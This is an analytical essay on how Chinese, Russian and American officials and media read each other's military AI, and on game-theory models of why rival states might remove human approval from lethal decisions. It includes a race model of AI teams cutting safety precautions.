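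The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) emphasizes speed. The PLA's main operational concept, "multi-domain precision warfare", would use AI and big data to find weak points in American forces and help commanders make "swift and informed" decisions. The Pentagon describes joint forces under a centralized command, which suits improved headquarters software but is hard to reconcile with machines that act on their own. It lists "decision-making assistance" among China's AI investments and says the PLA is still developing the theory, doctrine and operational concepts for intelligentized warfare.

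The Pentagon's wording is looser in places. California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military* quotes a sentence beginning "China believes the next revolution in military affairs will occur" when militaries move to intelligentized warfare. The sentence attributes one belief to a whole country, but PLA writers disagree about how sharp a break AI will bring. In a passage on microchips, the Pentagon mentions "unbridled sense-making" and "tailored combat responses" through unmanned vehicles. A journalist who quoted only those phrases could make the report sound far more alarming than its main account of Chinese AI.

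The Pentagon uses these findings to support a general case for military strength. In the preface to the 2025 edition, it promises to deter China "through strength, not confrontation" and wants more contact between the two militaries. The Pentagon does not argue that Chinese AI requires the United States to remove human approvals. However, DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* reported the Pentagon's finding that Chinese language models had narrowed the gap with American ones alongside news that the department had just given its own workforce a platform for commercial AI models.

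### The Army's stronger claim

The Army's Training and Doctrine Command wrote in a paper on large-scale combat from 2024 to 2034 that China's leaders worry about corruption in the PLA, "especially at the lower levels", and want "to the extent possible" to take the individual soldier out of decision-making "in favor of machine-driven guidance". It contrasted this with the US Army, which relies on its soldiers' intuition and improvisation. SOFREP's *Army identifies China's emerging precision attack strategy* reprints the main passage.

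This is close to a claim about machine authority, but "guidance" is ambiguous. It could mean that a driver follows a route from a tablet while an officer still decides where the unit goes and whom it attacks. The driver would lose some discretion, but the machine would gain very little power over the use of force. It could also mean that software assigns a target and the soldier has to shoot at it, which would be much more serious.

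The stated motive also fits the remedy poorly. Targeting software would not stop a supply sergeant from selling fuel, although fuel-tracking software might. The best-documented corruption cases also concern the top of the PLA. The 2025 China report lists investigations or suspected suspensions that reached members of the Central Military Commission. A leadership worried about its generals might want closer control of headquarters, but the Army was writing about individual soldiers. An essay in Small Wars Journal argues more plausibly that the PLA's ground forces turn to technology, including unmanned systems, because they lack combat experience and cannot practise mission command. This explanation better matches the PLA's own complaints about its officers.

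The Army's wording also changed as others repeated it. *Chinese Intelligentized Warfare Grows Stronger*, an article on the technology news site Inside Telecom, quoted the passage without "especially at the lower levels", which makes corruption seem equally common throughout the PLA. The article then went beyond the quotation, which concerned guidance for a soldier, and said that China "favors autonomous systems for offensive operations". One article on a small site doesn't show how the wider press reads Army papers, but it does show how quickly a vague phrase can take on a more dangerous meaning.

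The command later began a series of papers on likely opponents. Sullivan (2025) introduced the first, *How China Fights in Large-Scale Combat Operations*, and named Russia, Iran and North Korea as subjects for later ones. T2COM (2026), the command's successor, argues in a follow-up that the US Army must understand the PLA to play a leading part in a possible war with China. The stated purpose is to prepare soldiers for an opponent, a more modest use of foreign texts than justifying a weapon.

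In 2026 Ross Coffman, a retired general and former deputy head of Army Futures Command, made the claim about machine authority without the Army's qualifiers. He said that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were aiming to replace humans with AI, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*. His example was a weapon whose sensor detects movement and fires automatically. The article gives no Chinese or Russian source for his claim. Another retired officer quoted in the article gives land mines as an example of the autonomous defensive weapons that the US military has long used. Coffman's example is much more like a land mine than an AI with command authority.

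A photo caption in the article states that China and Russia "have no qualms" about replacing humans, without attributing the claim to Coffman. In the same article, a Pentagon official's sworn declaration describes how American forces used AI against Iran to strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. American military leaders gave the assurance that people still made those decisions, and Chinese readers have as much reason to question it as Americans have to question *PLA Daily*.

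### Capabilities, intentions and motives

The best defence of this use of foreign statements is that military planners cannot wait for proof. Work said that he was building a programme around adversaries' capabilities, "not necessarily intentions". An air-defence system that the Army orders in 2026 may have to face the drones of 2035. By then, a software update could allow a drone that now waits for an operator to attack without one, and the defenders might not learn of the change until the drone arrived. Published articles about the commander's final say offer little reassurance, because a government that planned to delegate could still print them.

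This justifies preparing for autonomous weapons, but it does not justify everything officials have said about rivals. Work's hypothesis is about authoritarian leaders' intentions. A planner who cares about capabilities would learn more from tests, purchases and captured equipment than from Gerasimov's prediction. Boasts are also as easy to make as reassurances, so analysts should hold both to the same standard of proof. If they dismiss *PLA Daily* when it promises human control but believe a drone maker when it promises autonomous killing, Chinese statements can only make them more worried.

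Critics also warn of mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks the way one does. The Army runs some risk of this when it suggests, as Inside Telecom reported, that China's multi-domain precision warfare may resemble the American project to link all the services' sensors and weapons. The two may be similar, but the comparison could lead Americans to assume that China has the same plans and problems. Work's hypothesis carries the opposite risk, because it exaggerates how different the rival is. By 2021 he was saying that the side with the best algorithms would have "a decisive advantage", which is nearly what Li Minghai had written about the "algorithm game". Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* reported on a Pentagon war game, cited by Work, in which less experienced officers with AI beat veterans without it. Americans say China is interested in such tools partly to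 make up for inexperienced officers.

Funding and business interests are another reason for caution about Work's claims. In his 2015 speech, he openly argued for changing the defence programme, and he wanted Congress to keep supporting the effort under later administrations. When he spoke to Axios about competition with China, he sat on the advisory board of SparkCognition Government Systems, an AI company. That interest does not make him wrong, and he had held similar views in office, but his claims need evidence that does not rely on his reputation. Plenty of evidence, including the PLA's own procurement notices, supports the claim that China wants faster decisions and better decision support. For the claim that authoritarian leaders prefer machines to people, Work offered only a Soviet plan and a plausible guess about their motives.

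## How do Chinese and Russian observers read American military AI?

Chinese military writers mostly take it as fact that the United States uses AI, and think it may delegate decisions to AI later. They tend to recommend that China keep up with the technology and that people stay in control of it. Chinese officials go further and suggest that the United States is letting algorithms decide who lives and dies, but they use the accusation to argue for international rules. Hardly any of these writers and officials argue that China should hand decisions to machines on the grounds that the United States has done so. The evidence on Russian observers is thinner and comes mainly from news outlets.

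### What the PLA took from the Pentagon

The PLA was studying American plans for military AI, mainly Robert Work's Third Offset Strategy, before Xi made intelligentization an official goal. In *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare* (2017), Kania found that studying them had influenced the PLA's first ideas about AI in war. Kania cites a *PLA Daily* article by Pang Hongliang that announced the dawn of an "intelligentization military revolution" on 28 January 2016, about six weeks after Work's speech on the strategy.

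PLA thinkers also analysed Deep Green, a mid-2000s programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its software was meant to predict how a battle might develop and compare a commander's options during the fighting. Major General Hu Xiaofeng, chief engineer of a Chinese war-gaming project, discussed it at length in a 2016 lecture. John Boyd's "OODA loop" also recurs in PLA writing.

Most of what the PLA borrowed was therefore meant to help commanders decide faster. Work's strategy paired people with machines and relied on human intuition, and Kania thought the PLA might do something similar. The idea of a battlefield "singularity" went beyond the American model.

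The PLA also had sources of its own. In 2015, months before Work's speech, Major General Wang Kebin described China's information revolution as moving from digitalization through networks to "intelligentization". The AlphaGo match followed in 2016. Kania shows that PLA writers read American plans closely, but it is harder to establish what they would have thought without those plans.

This borrowing makes it harder to use either side's texts as evidence. Suppose a PLA officer reads an American plan for combat at machine speed and writes an essay saying that future wars will be too fast for people. An American official cites the essay in a request for faster weapons, and a second PLA officer then cites the request. The four documents agree, but they contain only one independent forecast. Work's speech was part of such a chain, since it drew on Gerasimov and on Soviet plans. The forecast could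 still be right, but the agreement between Chinese and American texts supports it less than it seems to.

### An officer's guide to foreign armies

*PLA Daily* regularly reports on foreign forces. In October 2026 it published *人工智能重塑现代战争指挥保障体系* ("AI reshapes the command-support system of modern war") by Li Jianping and Ji Fengzhu. Both work at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College, where another team built the laboratory "AI commander".

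Li and Ji begin with a US Air Force experiment at Nellis Air Force Base, which tested whether AI could process battlefield data, propose actions and help commanders decide. They report as fact that the Pentagon provides generative AI through a platform called GenAI.mil, that it has started an "Agent Network" project, and that Maven now includes a tool that searches public information on its own. They also write that American forces used a system called AMORPHOUS against Iran to coordinate different types of drones for scouting, jamming and strikes.

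These accounts do not claim that American software chooses whom to kill. According to Li and Ji, many armies are building command systems in which AI works through the options and a person makes the final decision. Their clearest example of delegation is Russia's Geran-2 and Lancet drones. They write that commanders need only mark out an area and set limits, and the drones then search for targets and attack by themselves. That may overstate what most of these drones do, since Estonia's foreign intelligence service calls today's Russian drones simple.

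The tone of Chinese observers seems to depend more on China's relations with each country than on how much authority that country gives its machines. They describe the Russian drones without criticism, yet they tell readers to be wary of Japan's planned "AI staff officer", which would only advise commanders and has a budget of about 100 million yen. They also mention the controversy over Lavender, an Israeli system that scores suspected militants and produces strike lists, and the risk it poses to civilians.

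Li and Ji say that only a military that keeps up with AI can build the command support it will need. But they also warn that algorithms spread the harm from a misjudgement as fast as they operate, so human review and traceable responsibility must develop alongside systems that assess strikes. If such a system wrongly reports that a missile battery survived an attack, and the report automatically triggers a second strike, nobody has time to notice that the battery was a decoy or that ambulances have arrived. Li and Ji want a person to check the assessment, but they don't say whether the second strike should wait for that check.

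Other Chinese outlets also mix facts with plans. In July 2026 a headline on the PLA's news site reported that the United States "plans" to set up a combat command for robots and autonomous systems (*美国拟成立“机器人与自主系统作战司令部”*). The word for "plans" (拟) is accurate and short enough for a headline. *深度运用于美伊冲突，AI是否正在改变战争？* ("Deeply used in the US-Iran conflict, is AI changing war?"), from the Sichuan Daily's outlet Chuanguan News, makes a bolder claim. Its summary says the conflict was the first in human history in which a large AI model worked in the operational command hub. A model in a command hub might summarize reports or pick targets, and the summary does not specify which.

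### AI that does not pull the trigger

The most careful Chinese account of American military AI is Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), by Zhang Aoran. Zhang relies heavily on Pentagon announcements, including the figure of more than 1.3 million GenAI.mil users within five months of its launch. That figure is good evidence of adoption but little evidence that the military is delegating decisions to AI, because an officer who uses the platform to shorten an email counts the same as one who uses it to plan a strike.

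Zhang treats commercial AI as an established part of classified military networks. Zhang says a model may not "pull the trigger", but it can influence how officers interpret a threat, which targets they consider first and how long they spend on each. An American official said that forces using Maven struck 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. If software ranked the targets, it influenced the campaign even if a person approved every attack.

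Zhang is also cautious about the explosion that killed at least 165 people at a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. An unnamed American official thought the United States was very likely responsible, but Zhang does not attribute the deaths to AI, because public evidence does not show that Maven or any other model caused the strike. Zhang instead uses the case to illustrate how outdated data and hurried checks could lead to such an error.

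The recommended response is better record-keeping. For high-risk uses, Zhang would have the military keep five kinds of record:

- the version and safety settings of the model
- the sources and dates of its data
- its outputs, with their confidence levels
- the human reviews, including recommendations that people rejected
- the commander's authorization and the legal review

If a strike hit a school, investigators could then tell whether the database was out of date, the software was wrong or an officer had ignored a warning. Zhang also wants longer reviews and independent legal checks where civilians are at risk. These proposals are for the American military. Zhang notes that China faces the same risks to human control and accountability, but does not ask the PLA to keep such records.

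### The defence ministry and *The Terminator*

On 11 March 2026 a reporter asked the Chinese defence ministry about American military AI, mentioning American operations against Venezuela and Iran and reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of companies' technology. The spokesman Jiang Bin warned against letting AI influence war decisions too much and against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death". He said such choices could one day bring about the disaster in the film *The Terminator*, according to the ministry's bilingual text, *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* ("Human primacy must be upheld in military applications of AI").

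Jiang did not say which decision an American algorithm had made. His sentence does not name the country he meant, and only the question he was answering makes that clear. The statement is therefore very weak evidence that the United States has delegated lethal decisions, and better evidence of how Beijing wants other governments to see American AI. Jiang called for human control and a UN-centred process for making rules. He also objected to any country using a lead in AI to seek absolute military dominance, an objection that would apply to the United States even if its officers approved every shot.

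In the English version of his answer, Jiang says that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control", a demand that Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) put in its opening sentence. The Chinese version leaves out this demand and says only that people should lead in military uses of AI, which would allow them to set the rules and leave the shooting to machines. The omission may be a drafting accident, since Chinese diplomats have often asked for human control of military AI. But foreign readers of the English text would think the ministry had made a firmer promise than the one Chinese readers saw.

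China's diplomats use less dramatic language. On 15 June 2026 the disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that military use of AI had become an irreversible trend and called for responsible use, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Xie Siqiang of the Academy of Military Science made a similar argument in *PLA Daily* in September, before an international security forum in Beijing. *推动智能向善，共筑安全屏障* (2026) ("Steer AI toward good and build a shared security barrier") warns that an out-of-control autonomous system could escalate a conflict, and calls for human control and international rules. Xie does not accuse the United States of anything, but foreign delegates were about to arrive, and the tone may reflect that audience as much as Xie's own views.

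### A threat that needs no delegation

Some Chinese strategists worry more about American AI's use in surveillance than about the decisions it may make. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, reports that they fear AI surveillance could help the United States locate China's nuclear launchers on land and at sea. The United States could then destroy them with precise long-range weapons and use better missile defences to intercept the few missiles that survived. China would lose confidence in its "second strike", its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

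If AI cuts the time needed to find a mobile launcher from two days to two hours, the launcher is in much more danger, even when an American general personally approves the attack. A promise to keep a human in the loop would therefore do little to reassure China about its nuclear forces. Puranen and Kukkola found that Russian military writers have the same fear of a first strike. Either government might respond by building more launchers or moving them more often, and neither measure requires giving a machine authority.

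### From Bloomberg to Chinese readers in a day

On 25 June 2026 Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, an internal document that discusses a larger future role for AI. The Russian news site Life.ru carried the story early the next morning. About two hours later Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, published a version in Chinese. These reports are evidence only of what Russian and Chinese readers were told, not of what the doctrine permits.

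Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026) has the stronger headline, which translates as "The Pentagon will entrust AI with choosing targets for strikes in future wars." The text is conditional, reporting that the new principles allow for a move to systems in which AI initiates action under human observation, and that future combat "may" require fully autonomous systems. It also reports that an operator currently always makes the decision, and cites a Pentagon official's assurance that current AI does not choose or attack targets on its own.

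The headline of Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) is somewhat milder and attributes to "media" the news that the Pentagon "allows AI to play a bigger role in future military target selection". "Allows" still suggests that someone has given permission, whereas the article's first sentence says only that AI may play a bigger role in future. Sputnik also included the official's denial and the rule that people initiate action.

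Both articles included the main caveats, so this was not censorship. The distortion was mostly in the headlines, which presented a possibility as a decision. Headlines have little room for qualifications, and American outlets distorted Gerasimov's views in much the same way.

Two smaller changes in Sputnik's Chinese text could also mislead. Life.ru printed the sentence about fully autonomous systems as a quotation from the American document. Sputnik printed it without quotation marks, so "our adversaries" appears in the outlet's own voice and the document's forecast reads like a plain statement about war. Life.ru also writes of AI acting under human "observation", which suggests a person on the loop, while Sputnik writes of human "control", which sounds stricter and more reassuring.

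Sputnik then undercut the official's denial by ending with earlier media reports that the US military had used Maven, running on the AI model Claude, to select targets in Iran. It wrongly called Maven a "flight control platform", when Maven handles intelligence and targeting data. The denial and the earlier reports could both be true, because software can suggest a target that a person then approves, but a reader could easily conclude that the official was lying.

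News outlets can also soften a claim when they repeat it. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* (2026) described Jiang as warning about "potential" American use of AI to affect war decisions, although he was answering a question about operations that had already taken place.

It is unclear how many people read the two Russian reports, or whether any PLA officer did. Officers with access to Bloomberg or Chinese intelligence would not need Sputnik. The reports matter more for the general public and for officials who see only a headline in a daily digest. These readers would also have learned that rivals' success with AI might push the United States toward full autonomy, and might reasonably have taken "rivals" to mean Russia and China.

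### A reason to keep up and a reason for rules

Chinese authors have described the competitive pressure for years. PLA Daily (2020) warned in a 7 May commentary that no great power dares to fall behind in military AI, even while the technology is too weak to be reliable. It called this a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does what is safest for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. It also warned that human supervision might weaken greatly or disappear, from tactics up to strategic decisions, and that shorter decision times would tempt states to strike first.

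Chinese academics tend to conclude that China should prepare. In *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响* (2024) ("The trend toward AI in American military strategy and its effects"), Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao predicted that American changes would prompt matching ones elsewhere, and advised China to watch closely and get ready. Another Chinese study, *美国军事人工智能战略的调整* ("The adjustment of US military AI strategy"), predicts that the Pentagon's AI strategy will intensify the arms race. The study's stated purpose is to inform both China's military intelligentization and its governance of AI safety.

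Qi Haotian of Peking University gives the fullest account of how China and the United States affect each other, in an essay in the Tsinghua University collection *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026) ("AI development, application and governance in China and the United States"). Qi writes that each side fears falling behind, so it treats the other's new deployments as pressure and invests as much or more in response. Both could lose their security even if they win the race. Qi nonetheless credits the United States with real restraints, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. Zhang is more doubtful, because the directive's word "appropriate" leaves much open to interpretation.

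Qi argues that each country is dissatisfied with its present position and wants AI to change the balance in its favour. Qi therefore denies that the competition is a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind. If Qi is right, clearing up misunderstandings would not be enough to stop the competition, because a Chinese planner who was certain that American officers approve every strike would still want better AI than theirs.

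Chinese authors thus cite American adoption of AI as a reason to adopt it too, but they cite alleged American delegation mainly as a reason for rules. The November 2026 *PLA Daily* essay on micro decision centres comes closest to connecting competition with delegation, but it cites no decision that a rival has handed over to AI. These texts support the part of the ratchet claim about perception much better than the part about delegating in response. Still, "keeping up" could lead to delegation without anyone arguing for it. If the PLA copies an American system that coordinates a hundred drones, it will also have to decide how much the software may do between human instructions.

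The calls for rules deserve some scepticism too. A country that believes it is behind benefits from limits on the leader, and Jiang gives up nothing by demanding restraint from Washington. Li and Ji's request for human review is more convincing because they were writing for PLA officers, and the review would slow down those officers' own work.

Qi proposes a crisis channel for incidents involving AI, a modest measure that would not depend on either side's good faith. The two sides would use it to establish whether an anomaly is real, local, disguised or still spreading, and would leave blame for later. If a software fault turned a group of American drones toward the Chinese coast, for example, the American side could report when the fault began, which unit it affected and what that unit was doing to stop it. Chinese commanders might not believe the message, but they could check it against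 their radar before concluding that the United States had ordered an attack or that its software had started one.

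## Why would fear of a rival's delegation lead a state to delegate?

A government that would rather have people approve every strike may still hand the decision to machines if it fears that its rival will do so first. Few Chinese or American texts make this argument outright, but it follows from a standard theory of conflict between states. The logic is sound if the government believes that a force waiting for human approval would lose badly to one that doesn't wait, and that its rival is fairly likely to stop waiting. Critics have good reasons to doubt the first belief for most kinds of fighting, and outsiders can hardly check the second.

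### The stag hunt and the security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis starts from Rousseau's story about hunters. If they all stay, they catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he eats a little and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, so nobody gains by leaving as long as the others stay. But a hunter who suspects that someone else will leave may do better to chase a rabbit himself, and if he says so, the others have more reason to suspect that he will leave.

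States also face a security dilemma, in which what one state does to protect itself often makes others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any other country's coast. Some automated weapons, such as a gun that shoots down missiles close to a ship, protect their owner without alarming other states. Software that finds and attacks missile launchers without approval poses a threat similar to the navy's, even if its owner means to use it only in defence.

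Jervis thinks the dilemma is strong mainly because states fear being exploited, which means holding back while the other side does not. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but one that a surprise attack could destroy has to act without knowing. Horowitz (2026) applies similar reasoning to nuclear weapons in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. A country confident that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has little reason to take risks with AI in its nuclear forces. North Korea or Pakistan, which may feel more vulnerable, might find automation more tempting.

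Misperception can make the guess worse. Officials often fail to see that their own weapons alarm the other side, so when the other side arms in response, they take this as proof of hostile intent. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that any country that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. But Jervis also thinks some fear is justified. British leaders in the 1930s believed Hitler's grievances were limited, and their attempts to reassure him ended in disaster.

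Officials may also leave mutual restraint out of their calculations. Jervis cites a British army memo of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia built one and if both did, but left out the case where neither did. A Russian railway alone was the worst result for Britain, so the memo favoured building.

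### The argument from speed

Robert Work asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that decide faster than people, even if they decide badly. His question assumes that the rival has already delegated. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) quotes it as an example of a classic security dilemma. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, fears that each side will automate to keep up with the other until combat is too fast for people to control. Neither side would gain an advantage, and both would find it harder to limit or end a war.

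Trading firms have faced a similar pressure, and let software buy and sell within milliseconds because their competitors do. These programs have sometimes reacted to one another in ways that sent prices crashing within minutes. Stock exchanges now have "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too fast, but there is no regulator to halt a battle between armies.

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, explain that a weapon that decides for itself would have a military advantage over a remotely controlled one because it does not need a radio link or lose time while a signal travels to an operator and the order travels back. If two swarms of such weapons were close together in a crisis, each side's software would have a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack. It might mistake the glint of the sun for a rocket flame and strike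 back before anyone could check. During the Cold War, officers who received false warnings of a missile attack had 10 to 30 minutes to find the error.

The argument is strongest when each side is trying to hit the other first. It is weaker in the earlier example of 40 drones approaching an air-defence battery, because the drones arrive in five minutes whether an officer or a program launched them. The rival's delegation makes the defender's task harder only if it lets the rival send more drones at once, coordinate them better or react faster to the defence.

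Fear of a rival's weapons can also lead a state to delegate even when the rival has delegated nothing. According to most accounts, which Horowitz summarizes, the Soviet system Perimeter would check for a response from the General Staff after detecting a nuclear attack. If none came, it would automatically pass launch authority to local commanders, leaving the launch decision with people. The Soviet Union had reason to want such a system as long as an American strike could kill its leaders, even if an American president personally ordered the strike.

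### Two states, with invented numbers

A simple example shows how much fear it takes to make a state delegate. Suppose two rivals, Blue and Red, each decide whether to keep human approval of strikes or delegate approval to machines. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for Blue. They are illustrative and do not measure any real country's interests.

| | Red keeps human approval | Red delegates |
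|---|---|---|
| Blue keeps human approval | 10 | 0 |
| Blue delegates | 8 | 4 |

Blue's best outcome is for both sides to keep human approval, as in the stag hunt, and its worst is to keep approval while Red delegates. Suppose Blue thinks Red will delegate with probability *p*. Keeping approval is then worth 10(1 − *p*) to Blue on average, and delegating is worth 8(1 − *p*) + 4*p*, or 8 − 4*p*. Delegating is better when 8 − 4*p* is greater than 10 − 10*p*, so when *p* is above 1/3.

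If Blue puts the chance that Red will delegate at 40 percent, keeping approval is worth 6 and delegating is worth 6.4. Blue therefore delegates, even though it would prefer mutual restraint and thinks Red will probably show restraint. If Red has the same payoffs and expects this, it delegates too, and both end up with 4 instead of 10. Blue will then believe its fear of Red was justified, although its own decision made Red delegate.

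Small changes in a state's estimate of the chance that its rival will delegate matter only near the threshold at which the state would delegate too. If an alarming essay in *PLA Daily* raised the American estimate from 30 to 35 percent, it could change the decision, but a rise from 5 to 10 percent would not. The same essay could have a large effect in one year and none in another, depending on how high the estimate already was.

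The risk of accidents makes delegation less attractive. If Blue expects accidents to lower the value of delegating by 2, delegating is worth 6 when Red keeps approval and 2 when Red delegates. Blue now delegates only if *p* is above 2/3. A government that gives less weight to accidents will delegate at a lower *p*. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, quote US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people want.

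Fear stops mattering if delegating alone is valuable enough, because a state would then delegate even if it were certain that its rival would not. Suppose Blue gets 12 instead of 8 from delegating alone, with no loss from accidents. Blue then does better by delegating whether Red keeps human approval (12 against 10) or delegates (4 against 0). If Red's payoffs are the same, the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both delegate and get 4, although both would prefer the 10 from mutual restraint. Jervis points out that states may still cooperate if they play the game repeatedly, because each can punish the other later.

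The Peking University scholar Qi Haotian thinks both China and the United States want AI to shift the balance of power, which is closer to this second case. The political scientist Charles Glaser, whom Scharre cites, argues that making a rival less secure is sometimes sensible, for example because it may deter an attack. A state's response to convincing evidence that its rival is holding back from delegation would help to show its motive, because a state that delegates out of fear should then hold back too, while one that seeks an advantage will not.

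### Why a state might not go back

So far, Blue could reverse its decision without any loss. If Blue has already delegated, the original payoffs apply, and returning to human approval lowers its payoff by 1, then returning yields 10 − 10*p* − 1 and continuing to delegate yields 8 − 4*p*. Blue returns only if *p* is below 1/6. If returning lowers its payoff by 2 or more, Blue never returns, however peaceful Red seems.

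As a result, a temporary rise in one state's estimate that its rival will delegate can lead to lasting delegation. Suppose Blue puts the chance of Red delegating at 20 percent and keeps human approval. An intelligence report then raises its estimate to 50 percent, and Blue delegates. When the report turns out to be false, the estimate falls back to 20 percent. This is still above 1/6, the level above which Blue continues to delegate, so Blue does not return to human approval, although it would have kept it if the report had never arrived.

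Changing the software back may cost almost nothing. Altmann and Sauer note that autonomy in a weapon could come down to a checkbox on a screen. The larger costs are likely to come from what the military did after it ticked the box:

- **Disbanded staffs.** Horowitz warns that countries that fully trust early-warning software may cut the number of watch officers or remove them altogether. In 1983 one such officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged a Soviet warning of American missiles to be false. A military that has dismissed its watch officers must recruit and train new ones before it can rely on people again.
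- **Lost skills.** Officers who stay may forget how to do the work by hand. The *PLA Daily* essay on military agents by Kong Rui and colleagues gave the same warning.
- **Forces sized for machine control.** In an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre observed that armies are divided into squads, platoons and companies because no commander can direct 10,000 soldiers individually. Software might coordinate 10,000 drones. If one operator can control ten of them, a military that wants people back in control has to find 1,000 operators or ground most of the drones.
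- **Missing equipment.** A drone built without a radio link cannot ask for approval, whatever its software says.

Accidents can work against the ratchet. Horowitz describes "adoption backsliding", in which early failures turn a bureaucracy against a technology as a whole. In the example, suppose Blue learns from an accident that delegating lowers its payoff by 2 more than it had thought. If going back lowers its payoff by 1, Blue now does so whenever *p* is below 1/2, so an estimate of 20 percent is low enough. But if Blue has dismissed so many people that going back would lower its payoff by 4, it keeps delegating even after the accident.

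Militaries have sometimes taken back authority they had delegated to weapons. In the 1980s the US Navy had an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that could fly beyond the horizon and search for Soviet ships on its own. The Navy withdrew it in the 1990s. In a 2018 talk at the Carnegie Council, Scharre said that people in the Navy had questioned when they would use it, because a ship carries few of these expensive missiles and would waste one by firing it without knowing where the enemy was. The collapse of the Soviet Union had also removed the fleet it was meant to fight. The Navy had other weapons and had not reorganized itself around this one, so withdrawing it was probably easy. Returning to human approval would be much harder for a force modelled on the "micro decision centres" in the November 2026 *PLA Daily* essay.

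### When competitors cut precautions

Human approval is a precaution that takes time but may catch errors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens to precautions when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins.

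The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster worth 0 to everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each other team, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If two teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and μ and *e* are both 1, a team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth *s*, the team's level of safety, so it gains about 0.01 × *s*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, which reduces its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss as long as *s* is above 1/2. Both teams therefore cut their safety to 1/2, a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its own choice. The chance of disaster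 is then 50 percent.

With five teams instead of two, the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. If there are two teams with half the enmity, both take full precautions and the danger disappears. When two teams with full enmity know each other's capabilities as well as their own, the average risk rises from 50 to about 67 percent, because a leading team that knows its rival is close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead.

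The model's main result is that rivalry can lead each team to take risks it would otherwise avoid. More enmity always increases the danger, and adding teams usually does too. Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. Similarly, a general might remove an approval step after learning that the enemy's software is nearly as good as their own. But this result only covers information about capability. In the example of Blue and Red, learning that the enemy still requires human approval makes delegation less likely.

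Armstrong and colleagues call the gradual loss of precautions a "ratchet effect", but nothing in their model makes precautions hard to restore. If enmity fell, the teams would choose more safety again. Their race also ends with a winner, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Arbel and Tokson, in their criticism of the "AI race" with China, argue that military competition has no such end. The weaker side's weapons can also cause a disaster, as when an automatic battery shoots down an airliner. The model supports the claim that rivals may weaken human control to keep up with each other, but it cannot show that the change would last.

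### Does the faster side win?

Blue's fear depends on getting 0 if it keeps human approval while Red delegates. If Blue could still get 3, it would delegate only when *p* was above 2/3, the same threshold as with the accident cost. If it could get 4, it would do equally well against a delegating Red whether or not it kept human approval, and fear would never be a reason to delegate. The debate about speed is largely about how low this payoff is.

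Scharre told the Carnegie Council that a sudden "flash war" between robots was probably not very plausible, because ships, vehicles and drones need time to move. Even if two machines started shooting at each other, people could begin to react. Scharre worried more about cyberspace, where programs can attack and respond within milliseconds. In 2025, Scharre told Rodriguez that drones seemed to be making the front in Ukraine more static. Each side can see the other gathering troops for an attack and prepare for it, so faster decisions have not produced quick victories there.

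AI can also give people more time to decide. Horowitz suggests that software might recognize a missile launch sooner, leaving a leader longer to respond. If it saves two minutes on a ten-minute warning, the leader can spend them checking whether the warning is real. Decision support of this kind reduces the pressure to delegate. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz has also pointed out that a country fighting at machine speed can lose faster as well as win faster.

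The belief that speed wins can influence states even if it is wrong. Jervis describes how Bismarck's short, successful wars convinced European leaders that the attacker had the advantage. They armed and planned for that kind of war before 1914, but trenches and machine guns then gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. A mistaken belief in machine speed could also last through a long peace because, as Scharre notes, militaries never really know what will work until they fight.

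### Machines that make the wrong decision faster

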